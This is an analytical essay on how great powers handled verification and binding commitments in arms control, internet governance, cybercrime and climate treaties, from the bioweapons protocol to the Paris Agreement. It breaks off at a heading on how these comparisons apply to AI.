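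### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and from 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol to add some. The draft required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and to accept a limited number of visits. It also allowed investigations of suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no amount of redrafting would fix it. The United States gave several reasons:

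- Visitors could learn the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies.
- Visits to biodefence laboratories could show which attacks the country was preparing for and where its defences were weak.
- Some countries, including Iran and China, wanted the protocol to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment.
- The visits would rarely catch a cheater, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

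The visits could be both too intrusive and too weak, as the first and last reasons imply, because a short visit to a vaccine factory could easily miss weapons work and still reveal how the company makes its vaccine. This is close to the worst case for Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials said the work was defensive and legal, but visits might have raised awkward questions, so the biodefence objection was probably sincere.

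Gallagher writes that President George W. Bush's officials also considered formal arms control dangerous if it hindered any military capability the United States might need. In December 2001 they tried to end the mandate for the negotiations, which went further than was necessary to stop one bad draft.

### Chemical weapons and the unused challenge inspection

The United States, Russia and China accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. Its members must destroy their chemical weapons and declare the factories that make certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has carried out thousands of routine inspections. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all of its declared stock, about 40,000 tonnes. The United States finished destroying its stock of roughly 28,000 tonnes in 2023.

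Chemical companies have trade secrets too, so commercial confidentiality alone can't explain why the biological protocol failed. The American chemical industry helped design the inspections and lobbied for the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their military value for countries with nuclear arms. Washington and Moscow had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, so in Downs and colleagues' terms the convention was less deep for them than the tonnages suggest.

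The convention's strictest provision is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site, declared or not, in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, while the CTBT would require a majority vote to start one. To protect its secrets, the inspected state can negotiate what the team sees, cover equipment and put papers away. It can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country.

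No state appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the team found nothing, and could face a challenge in return. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the poison. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but it must be weak after almost thirty years without one.

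The US Senate also weakened the provision domestically when it approved the convention in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition bars inspectors from taking samples out of the United States for analysis. Another requires a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the site's owner resists. In 1998 Congress went further and passed a law that lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention, which the United States had accepted, allows inspections "anywhere" and gives members no such right to refuse.

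### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because each tested one before 1967. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards. The agency audits each country's records, installs cameras and seals, and sends inspectors to check that no nuclear material is missing.

The five nuclear-armed members don't have to accept any of this. Each has made a "voluntary offer", a list of civilian sites that the agency may inspect, and the agency usually picks only a few. The state can take sites off the list, and its weapons plants are never on it. President Johnson made the American offer in 1967 to answer complaints from West Germany, Japan and others that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. The United States also accepted the agency's stronger inspection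 rules, drawn up after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, but with an exemption that lets it refuse access on national security grounds.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone else, which they had little wish to do. They must also negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors to enforce this.

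Many countries accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had reasons of their own to join. Most did not want the bomb as long as their neighbours also went without it. They also gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and many were protected by a nuclear-armed ally. Because many weaker members benefited from the treaty, go-it-alone power, meaning the ability of powerful states to proceed without the others, explains only part of its success.

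The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. India still calls the treaty discriminatory.

### Bans the great powers stayed out of

In the mid-1990s many governments wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines, which kill civilians long after a war ends. UN talks required consensus and produced only restrictions, such as a rule that mines must contain enough metal for detectors to find. The United States, Russia and China accepted those restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to write a full ban outside the UN, where no great power could block the text.

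The United States joined the final negotiations on the landmine treaty in 1997 and asked for an exception for its mines in South Korea and a nine-year delay. When the others refused, President Clinton declined to sign. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted a ban in 2008. More than 160 countries have joined the landmine treaty and more than 110 the cluster munition treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

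The great powers stayed out of both treaties because they wanted to keep the weapons. Fear of inspectors explains little, since members mostly report on themselves and neither treaty has a standing inspectorate. Of the refusals in the table, these are the clearest evidence that solving the verification problem would not always produce a deal.

The bans still had some influence on countries that had not joined them. The United States used very few anti-personnel mines after 1991 and for decades did not export any. But the war in Ukraine weakened that restraint. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, and between late 2025 and early 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. They cited the threat from Russia, which had joined neither treaty.

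### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and they regularly exchanged data on their forces. No outside body helped judge compliance.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Russia suspended both inspections and data exchanges, but said it would continue to respect the treaty's limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that Putin demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and wanted Britain and France to join the talks. He also called it absurd to admit American inspectors to bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. Both countries had tolerated the inspections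 for years, so the visits were no more revealing than before, but Russia now considered the information more dangerous, or said it did.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its limits informally for another year. Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally answered, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Axios reported that the two governments had discussed a six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not.

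A count of deployed warheads is much harder to confirm without inspections. The treaty had also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other national technical means, and the Council on Foreign Relations considers that commitment an important source of confidence. NTI, an American research group on nuclear threats, fears that each side will now plan for the worst.

The United States wants a new treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START left out, and China's growing arsenal. China has long replied that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Inspections would not resolve this dispute, because a freeze at those numbers would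 lock in China's inferiority, and equal limits would either force the United States and Russia to cut most of their warheads or let China build thousands more.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 warheads, and that doing so would be hard for him. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two cut their arsenals first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission could be a small opening, or Xi may just have been polite to his guests.

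## What does internet governance show about a state that already leads?

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American missile force, so the two could bargain as near-equals. No other country was close to matching the United States in the early internet. American engineers had designed the network, American companies ran much of it, and the American government supervised the one part that needs central coordination.

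### How Washington came to oversee the domain name system

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system translates names such as "example.org" into those numbers. The root zone file, at the top of the system, is the master list of endings such as .com and .cn. If an ending is missing from the list, names that use it are, for practical purposes, unusable.

The internet grew out of a Defense Department network, so the US government originally paid for this system and hired the contractors who ran it. In 1998 it handed management to a new California non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Network operators, companies, user groups and governments all take part in ICANN's decisions, an arrangement known as "multistakeholder" governance. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the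 US Commerce Department, kept a contract that let it approve or refuse every change to the root zone file.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016) describes this role as clerical in practice, because NTIA never refused a change ICANN had decided on. The contract also let the United States step in if ICANN went bankrupt or fell under one group's control. Other governments could only advise ICANN.

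Other governments worried about how Washington might use its position. *Jefferson Rebuffed* (Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz, 2007) recounts that in August 2005 American officials protested against a planned .xxx domain for pornographic sites. ICANN postponed its decision and rejected the plan the following year. But ICANN did not always do what Washington wanted. After the invasion of Iraq, it refused the American administrator's request to assign the .iq domain to the incoming Iraqi government. It also approved .xxx in 2011 despite continuing American doubts, and the NTIA, the US agency that oversaw such changes, did not block it.

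### The world summit of 2003–2005

At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, China, Brazil and many other countries wanted governments to have more say over domain names and IP addresses. In June 2005 the United States announced, in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System*, that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the domain name system's root. The Brazilian delegation later complained that "only one nation decides for all of us".

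In September the European Union unexpectedly proposed a compromise. A new intergovernmental body would set policy, and ICANN would keep running daily operations. The new body would have to respect the internet's basic design, in which the network carries data without filtering it by content.

The United States refused. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the commerce secretary wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, that the internet needed to be free of "burdensome intergovernmental oversight and control", according to JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005). The journalist Kieren McCarthy, in *Read the letter from Condoleeza that won the internet governance battle*, reported that European diplomats privately admitted the letter's influence. Mueller (2005), in *Condi letter*, thought its influence was overstated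 because he found no argument in it that American officials had not already made.

The Europeans may have given way mainly because they had little leverage, since the United States would still control the root if the talks failed. The Tunis summit left ICANN alone and created the Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss and advise but not decide. Governments also recognised a need for "enhanced cooperation" on an equal footing. BTW Media's *Enhanced cooperation* points out that they named no institution where it would happen.

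Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz considered four explanations for the American refusal and found domestic interests and distrust of international institutions more convincing than the other two. Equipment makers and software companies had no reason to want a change, while ordinary users weren't organised. The Bush administration also preferred private self-regulation to new intergovernmental bodies. The other two explanations concerned the proposal's structure, and Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz were not persuaded that the United States refused because it delegated power upwards or because it did not protect individual rights.

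They saw the refusal as a missed chance to give the internet something like a constitution. But the European text did not define the principles meant to restrain the new body, and China would have helped interpret them. A government worried about censorship therefore had reason to doubt the proposal, whatever its other motives.

### Why the United States let the contract go

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. That October the main technical organisations, including ICANN, called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role if the transition plan had broad support and kept the system stable and open. It would not accept a replacement led by governments or an intergovernmental organisation.

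According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the handover thought the contract undermined the case the United States was making at the UN against government control of the internet, because it gave the United States a unique form of that control. Critics such as Senator Ted Cruz feared that repressive governments would gain influence, and Congress barred NTIA from spending money on the handover during the 2016 fiscal year. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request from four states to stop the handover.

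The United States gave up a veto it had never used. ICANN stayed in California under American law, and governments as a group still could not direct it. NTIA also kept a separate agreement with Verisign, the company that runs .com. This looks like Ikenberry's self-binding, in which a leading state gives up a privilege to protect an institution that suits it. The fit is imperfect because American officials had called their role temporary since 1998, so they may partly have been finishing a privatisation that was years late.

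### The Dubai conference

In December 2012 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held a conference in Dubai to update its 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab governments proposed giving all states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but withdrew the text after it leaked. European telephone companies wanted a "sending party pays" rule, which would have made companies such as Google pay networks to deliver their traffic.

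Neither proposal got into the treaty. Access Now, a digital rights group that attended with the Swedish delegation, noted that the treaty did not regulate the routing of traffic either. Governments did add short articles on network security and spam, and they adopted a separate non-binding resolution about the internet. The American delegation still objected because it opposed extending the treaty to the internet at all.

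ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries* records that 89 countries signed the WCIT treaty, including Russia and China. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reports that the United States and 55 other countries refused to sign, though the usual count is 55 including the United States. Some of the 55 only wanted to consult their capitals first.

The new rules took effect in 2015 for the countries that accepted them, and the rest kept the 1988 version. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* had predicted that the two rulebooks would cause confusion but have little immediate effect. Internet companies mostly exchange traffic under private contracts, which neither version replaced, so although the United States lost the argument at the conference, the loss cost American companies almost nothing.

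### Norms for state hacking

Governments have also tried to agree on how their own hackers should behave. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. For example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers use their territory. The General Assembly endorsed the norms in December. That month, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Moscow denied responsibility, and no UN body had authority to investigate.

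Russia and China proposed an International Code of Conduct for Information Security in 2011 and revised it in 2015. The code was voluntary, though it is often described as binding. Under the first version, states would have agreed to curb information that undermined other countries' political and social stability. Russia separately proposed a binding convention in 2011, and another in 2023 with a few allies.

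Western governments objected that international law already applied to cyberspace, that the Russian and Chinese texts would legitimise censorship, and that nobody could verify a ban on cyber weapons. The last objection is serious because states can easily copy and hide code, which is why Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in their "dead zone". The objection also suited the United States, which had some of the world's most capable hackers and would have lost the most from a limit on them.

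The countries asking for a treaty were also reluctant to clarify existing law. In 2017 the next group of experts failed to agree on a report. Cuba publicly rejected language on self-defence and countermeasures, which would have supported a victim's right to respond, and Russia and China reportedly shared its objections.

A later working group, open to all UN members, did better, adopting a final report by consensus on 11 July 2025 after eleven sessions over four years, according to the Stimson Center. The report created a permanent Global Mechanism for cybersecurity talks, which UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) describes as a central outcome of the process. The mechanism works by consensus and cannot investigate an attack or rule on who was responsible. Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) called the agreement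 a major achievement but raised concerns about the concessions made to reach consensus. Negotiators had dropped a planned group on international law and let individual governments exclude non-governmental organisations.

### Did the US–China understanding on commercial theft work?

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi made a narrower promise that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for companies' commercial advantage. The agreement was a political commitment with no inspectors, but it set up regular talks on cybercrime and a hotline.

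The agreement did not restrict ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people from a federal agency. Officials blamed China for the theft, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged that American agencies would not have hesitated to do the same. The United States wanted to stop China from stealing from companies without giving up its own spying.

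Outsiders measured compliance by counting the break-ins that security companies found on their customers' networks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the promise. In June 2016, however, another security company, FireEye, reported that active intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016.

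Supporters of the understanding credit that decline to diplomacy backed by threats, since the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions in 2015. But FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the hacking probably moved to more skilful teams in China's civilian intelligence service, whose break-ins were harder to detect.

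By late 2018, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its word. Prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets from dozens of companies for China's Ministry of State Security, and China denied the accusations.

Better detection would not have settled the disagreement, because whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's purpose. Stolen designs for a jet engine can help both an air force and a manufacturer, and an investigator who finds the break-in usually can't see who received the files. The promise, or the threat of sanctions behind it, most plausibly contributed to a real but temporary fall in easily detected commercial hacking, but FireEye's count can't show how much of the fall either one caused.

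### Two cybercrime treaties

The United States did accept binding rules on cybercrime. It helped draft the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and ratified it in 2006. The convention requires its parties to outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and to help each other collect electronic evidence. China and Russia did not join. Russia objected to an article that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government.

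Russia then campaigned for a UN treaty to replace the Budapest Convention. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Moscow wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* reports that a coalition of democracies kept most such offences out and modelled much of the text on the Budapest Convention. The General Assembly adopted the new treaty by consensus in December 2024, and 72 countries signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025.

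| | Budapest Convention | UN Cybercrime Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2025 |
| Status | In force, 82 parties by June 2026 | Not in force: 3 ratifications, needs 40 |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China | Outside | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia | Outside | Signed, plans to ratify with reservations |
| Evidence sharing | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of crimes carrying at least four years in prison |
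| Oversight | Committee of the parties | Conference of the parties |

Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reports that 96 countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, had signed the UN convention by 4 December 2026. The State Department told The Record at the time of the Hanoi signing ceremony that it was still reviewing the treaty. *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from the American think tank FDD, opposes the convention, arguing that it is a tool for repression and would draw democracies into helping. Supporters answer that a government may refuse a request for help that it considers discriminatory or political. Both sides are watching a January 2027 UN meeting on whether to negotiate an additional protocol, where Russia could bring back its longer list of crimes.

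Governments have been wary of outside scrutiny under this treaty too. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how non-governmental groups could take part in reviewing it. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that one issue is whether those groups may refer to the situation in particular countries. Parties to the convention can take unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice, but countries can opt out of this provision. All three countries that have ratified the convention (Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam) have opted out, according to Verdragenbank's treaty record, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States and China had both opted out of a similar clause in the UN's convention on organised crime.

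### Advantage or principle?

American officials defended private internet governance on principle, arguing that engineers adapt faster than diplomats and that authoritarian governments would use an international body to censor. Private governance also preserved the American lead, so either motive could explain the refusals of 2005 and 2012. There is some evidence that principle mattered, because Kenya and Peru also declined to sign the 2012 treaty in Dubai and had no lead to protect.

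The Budapest Convention shows that a leading state can accept a treaty that suits it. The convention called for other countries to adopt laws much like American ones, as Drezner's theory would predict, and did not open American intelligence agencies to inspection. China and Russia favoured treaties that strengthened governments' authority over networks at home. None of their proposals would have let foreigners examine their own hacking units, and China's later proposals for AI bodies include no foreign inspection either.

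The domain name system is also unusually easy for a leading state to keep control of. Everyone needs a common list of names, so governments that disliked American oversight kept using the root rather than split the internet. The United States held the root before anyone thought to negotiate over it, so it could get what it wanted by leaving things as they were. It had no such advantage in trying to stop Chinese hacking, where it had to make a promise of its own and threaten sanctions to get even a political commitment from China.

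## What does climate policy show about pledges in place of obligations?

Governments have tried both legal limits and voluntary pledges to control pollution of the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed every member to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries only, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. The United States still belongs to the Montreal Protocol, but it never ratified Kyoto and has left the Paris Agreement twice.

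### Why great powers joined the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to 0. The Soviet Union joined the same year and China in 1991.

Joining the Montreal Protocol was an easy choice for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the country about $21 billion and produce about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. The estimated benefits would still have been well over $1 trillion if no other country had acted. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, counts the United States among the nations for which acting alone was worthwhile. The companies that made CFCs were also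 the best placed to sell the replacements.

Other countries had less to gain. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an environmental treaty has to attract members, make them comply, and require large cuts, all at once. The Montreal Protocol did this by making it costly to stay out, since members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. From 1990 rich members also paid poorer members' compliance costs, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007. Poorer countries got more time but had to reach the same end point.

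An example with invented numbers shows how a trade ban changes the incentives. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and cutting a pollutant takes 4 points from the country that does it but gives all ten countries 1 point each. If they all cut, each is 6 points better off, but any one of them could gain 3 more by dropping out. Now suppose an outsider loses half a point for every member that refuses to trade with it. With seven members, an outsider would lose 3.5 points in trade to save 3, so it joins. With only five, it would lose 2.5, so it stays out. To address this problem, the Montreal Protocol was written to take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it.

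Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing because each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out. Members never had to impose the trade ban because the threat was enough. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India had planned to expand its CFC production, but joined in 1992 after its potential export market shrank and members promised payments.

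The Montreal Protocol led to deep cuts in CFC production. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that without the protocol, production would have tripled over fifty years. Members sometimes break the rules, but scientists can detect the resulting emissions in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen by 2019.

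### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average between 2008 and 2012, but it set no limits for China, India and other developing countries.

The US Senate had objected to this design before the negotiations ended. On 25 July 1997 it adopted the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution said the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted scheduled commitments in the same period, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. The resolution was advisory, and President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate for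 approval. President Bush rejected it in 2001.

Part of the American worry was "trade leakage". If only some countries limit emissions, factories that use a lot of energy may move to the others, so the first group loses industry and total emissions fall little. The Montreal Protocol limited this by restricting what countries consumed as well as what they produced, while Kyoto counted only emissions at home.

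Barrett compared countries' limits with their actual emissions in 2005, leaving out changes in forests and land use. The table shows some of the results, relative to each country's base year (usually 1990).

| Country | Kyoto limit | Emissions in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| United Kingdom | −12.5% | −14.8% |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% |
| United States (did not ratify) | −7% | +16.3% |

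Russia was far below its limit because Soviet industry had collapsed, and the Kyoto Protocol let it sell the unused allowance to other countries. Canada was far above its limit. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a penalty of 30 per cent. But it also had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one to cancel out the penalty. Barrett concluded that the penalty could not deter anyone, because countries had to impose it on themselves.

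Canada avoided the penalty without bargaining, by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. It gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The countries that stayed in all met their targets, some of them by buying credits. As Downs and colleagues would expect, their full compliance is weak evidence of how far the treaty changed their behaviour.

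### Who could check China's emissions?

At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, governments tried to agree on what would follow the Kyoto Protocol. The month before, China had announced that it would cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020. The United States wanted other countries to be able to check whether China did so. President Obama told the summit that an agreement without such accountability would be a "hollow victory".

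China was willing to report its own results, but it regarded international verification of measures it paid for itself as infringing its sovereignty. A 2007 negotiating text had called for developing countries' efforts to be "measurable, reportable and verifiable", in a sentence that also mentioned foreign money and technology. China took this to mean that outsiders could verify only what foreigners had helped pay for.

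Obama settled the verification dispute with Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa on the last day of the conference. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries would verify their own measures and report every two years, with "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty. Measures that received foreign support would be subject to full international verification. The accord was a political commitment, and because several countries objected, the conference only "took note" of it.

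China had already chosen its own target, so its resistance to verification was a separate objection. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security explains this resistance poorly, because coal statistics reveal little about missile bases. China may have had an economic motive as well as a concern for sovereignty. That June, the US House of Representatives had passed a bill that could have imposed charges on imports from countries without adequate climate policies, and verified figures would have made such charges easier to justify. Mark Lynas, who attended the leaders' talks with the Maldives delegation, reported that China also opposed a target, insisting on the removal of a long-term emissions goal that rich countries had set for themselves.

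### The design of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it does not legally require any country to reach a particular level of emissions. Each party must submit a national target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), every five years. It must also take domestic measures aimed at meeting the target, count its emissions by common methods, and let technical experts review its reports. Missing the target does not by itself break the treaty. A committee helps countries that fall behind on their procedural duties, but it cannot punish them. This approach is called "pledge and review".

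The reporting rules apply to both China and the United States, with some flexibility for developing countries that need it. China thus accepted more outside review than it had in Copenhagen, though the treaty calls for review to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty. On Abbott and colleagues' scales, obligation is high for submitting and reporting targets but very low for achieving them, and third parties have little authority.

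The United States nearly stayed out of the Paris Agreement over one word. On the last day of the conference, American lawyers noticed that Article 4.4 of the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts, where earlier drafts had said "should". Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept the change. The organisers called it a drafting error, and an official read out the correction along with some others just before governments adopted the text.

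The word "shall" would have turned a recommendation into a legal duty to have an absolute emissions target. The Obama administration would have found it much harder to argue that the president could join without a new Senate vote. With "should", the administration could treat the agreement as mostly procedural and rely on existing American law and the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had already approved. Obama joined on his own authority in September 2016, on the same day as China.

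### How pledge and review has performed

Expected warming under current policies has fallen from just under 4°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement to just under 3°C ten years later, according to *排出ギャップ報告書2025* (2025), the Japanese edition of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s annual summary. Global emissions are still close to their highest level ever, at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. But their growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to about 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

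The pledges are too weak to meet the agreement's own goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. If every country met its latest pledge, emissions in 2035 would be 11–15 per cent lower than in 2025. They would need to fall by 45 per cent to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a temporary overshoot. The UN figures in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) imply 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. Meeting every pledge would therefore reduce warming by only 0.2°C, so compliance is now a smaller problem than the weakness of the pledges.

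The Paris Agreement's designers hoped that each round of pledges would be stronger than the last. More than 130 countries had submitted new pledges by late March 2026, but these don't imply faster annual cuts than the old ones, according to the IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

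### The American exits

President Trump first took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, and President Biden brought it back in February 2021. Trump gave notice of a second withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and it took effect a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025).

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention itself, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The White House objected in a fact sheet that such bodies "conflict with U.S. sovereignty and economic strength", as quoted in SEEC's *Quitting the UNFCCC* (2026). The United States will be the first country to leave the convention. It gave formal notice on 27 February, so its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

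The Paris Agreement hardly restricted Trump, since he could have stayed in and submitted a very weak target. His decision to leave fits better with his general opposition to climate policy than with fear of a binding limit. Senate approval didn't protect the UN climate convention either, even though a treaty with the Senate's consent is supposed to be the firmest commitment an American president can make.

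Returning to the Paris Agreement may be harder for the United States than it was in 2021, because only parties to the convention can belong to it (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the withdrawal from the convention unlawful, thinks the next president could reverse it. If courts or senators disagreed, rejoining the convention could require another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

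### Did softness buy anything?

Defenders of the Paris design say a softer agreement got more countries to take part. Kyoto's limits never covered the United States or China, and Japan and Russia refused new limits after 2012. Nearly every country has made a pledge under the Paris Agreement. In 2025 China set its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7–10 per cent below their peak by 2035. UNEP says the agreement has been crucial in lowering warming forecasts and speeding up the adoption of renewable energy.

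Critics answer that countries mostly pledge what they already intend to do. Inside Climate News quotes Barrett as saying that the rest of the world "pretty much shrugged its shoulders" when India announced, shortly before the Paris conference, that it would double coal production. The price of solar panels has also fallen enormously, partly because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy that began before 2015. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris agreement, so the drop in the forecasts doesn't show how much the agreement contributed.

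The evidence that the Paris Agreement's nonbinding pledges secured participation is much stronger, at least for China, than the evidence that participation then led to large additional cuts. For the United States, the pledges secured about nine years of membership, with a short gap. But Kyoto gives little reason to think that legally binding targets alone would have done better, since they neither brought in the United States nor kept Canada. The Montreal Protocol gave reluctant countries a strong reason to join and comply, which both climate agreements lacked.

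Climate negotiators would find it hard to copy that. Almost every product involves some carbon, and making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions, so an accurate border charge is hard to calculate. The European Union adopted a border charge in 2023 for a few goods, including steel and cement. Barrett warned that blunter trade sanctions could look illegitimate and start a trade war. Sunstein stressed a more basic difference, which was that Americans thought protecting the ozone layer was much better value than protecting the climate. The lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that Sunstein had played down the differences between the two problems and relied too heavily on cost-benefit analysis.

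### Where the comparison with AI breaks

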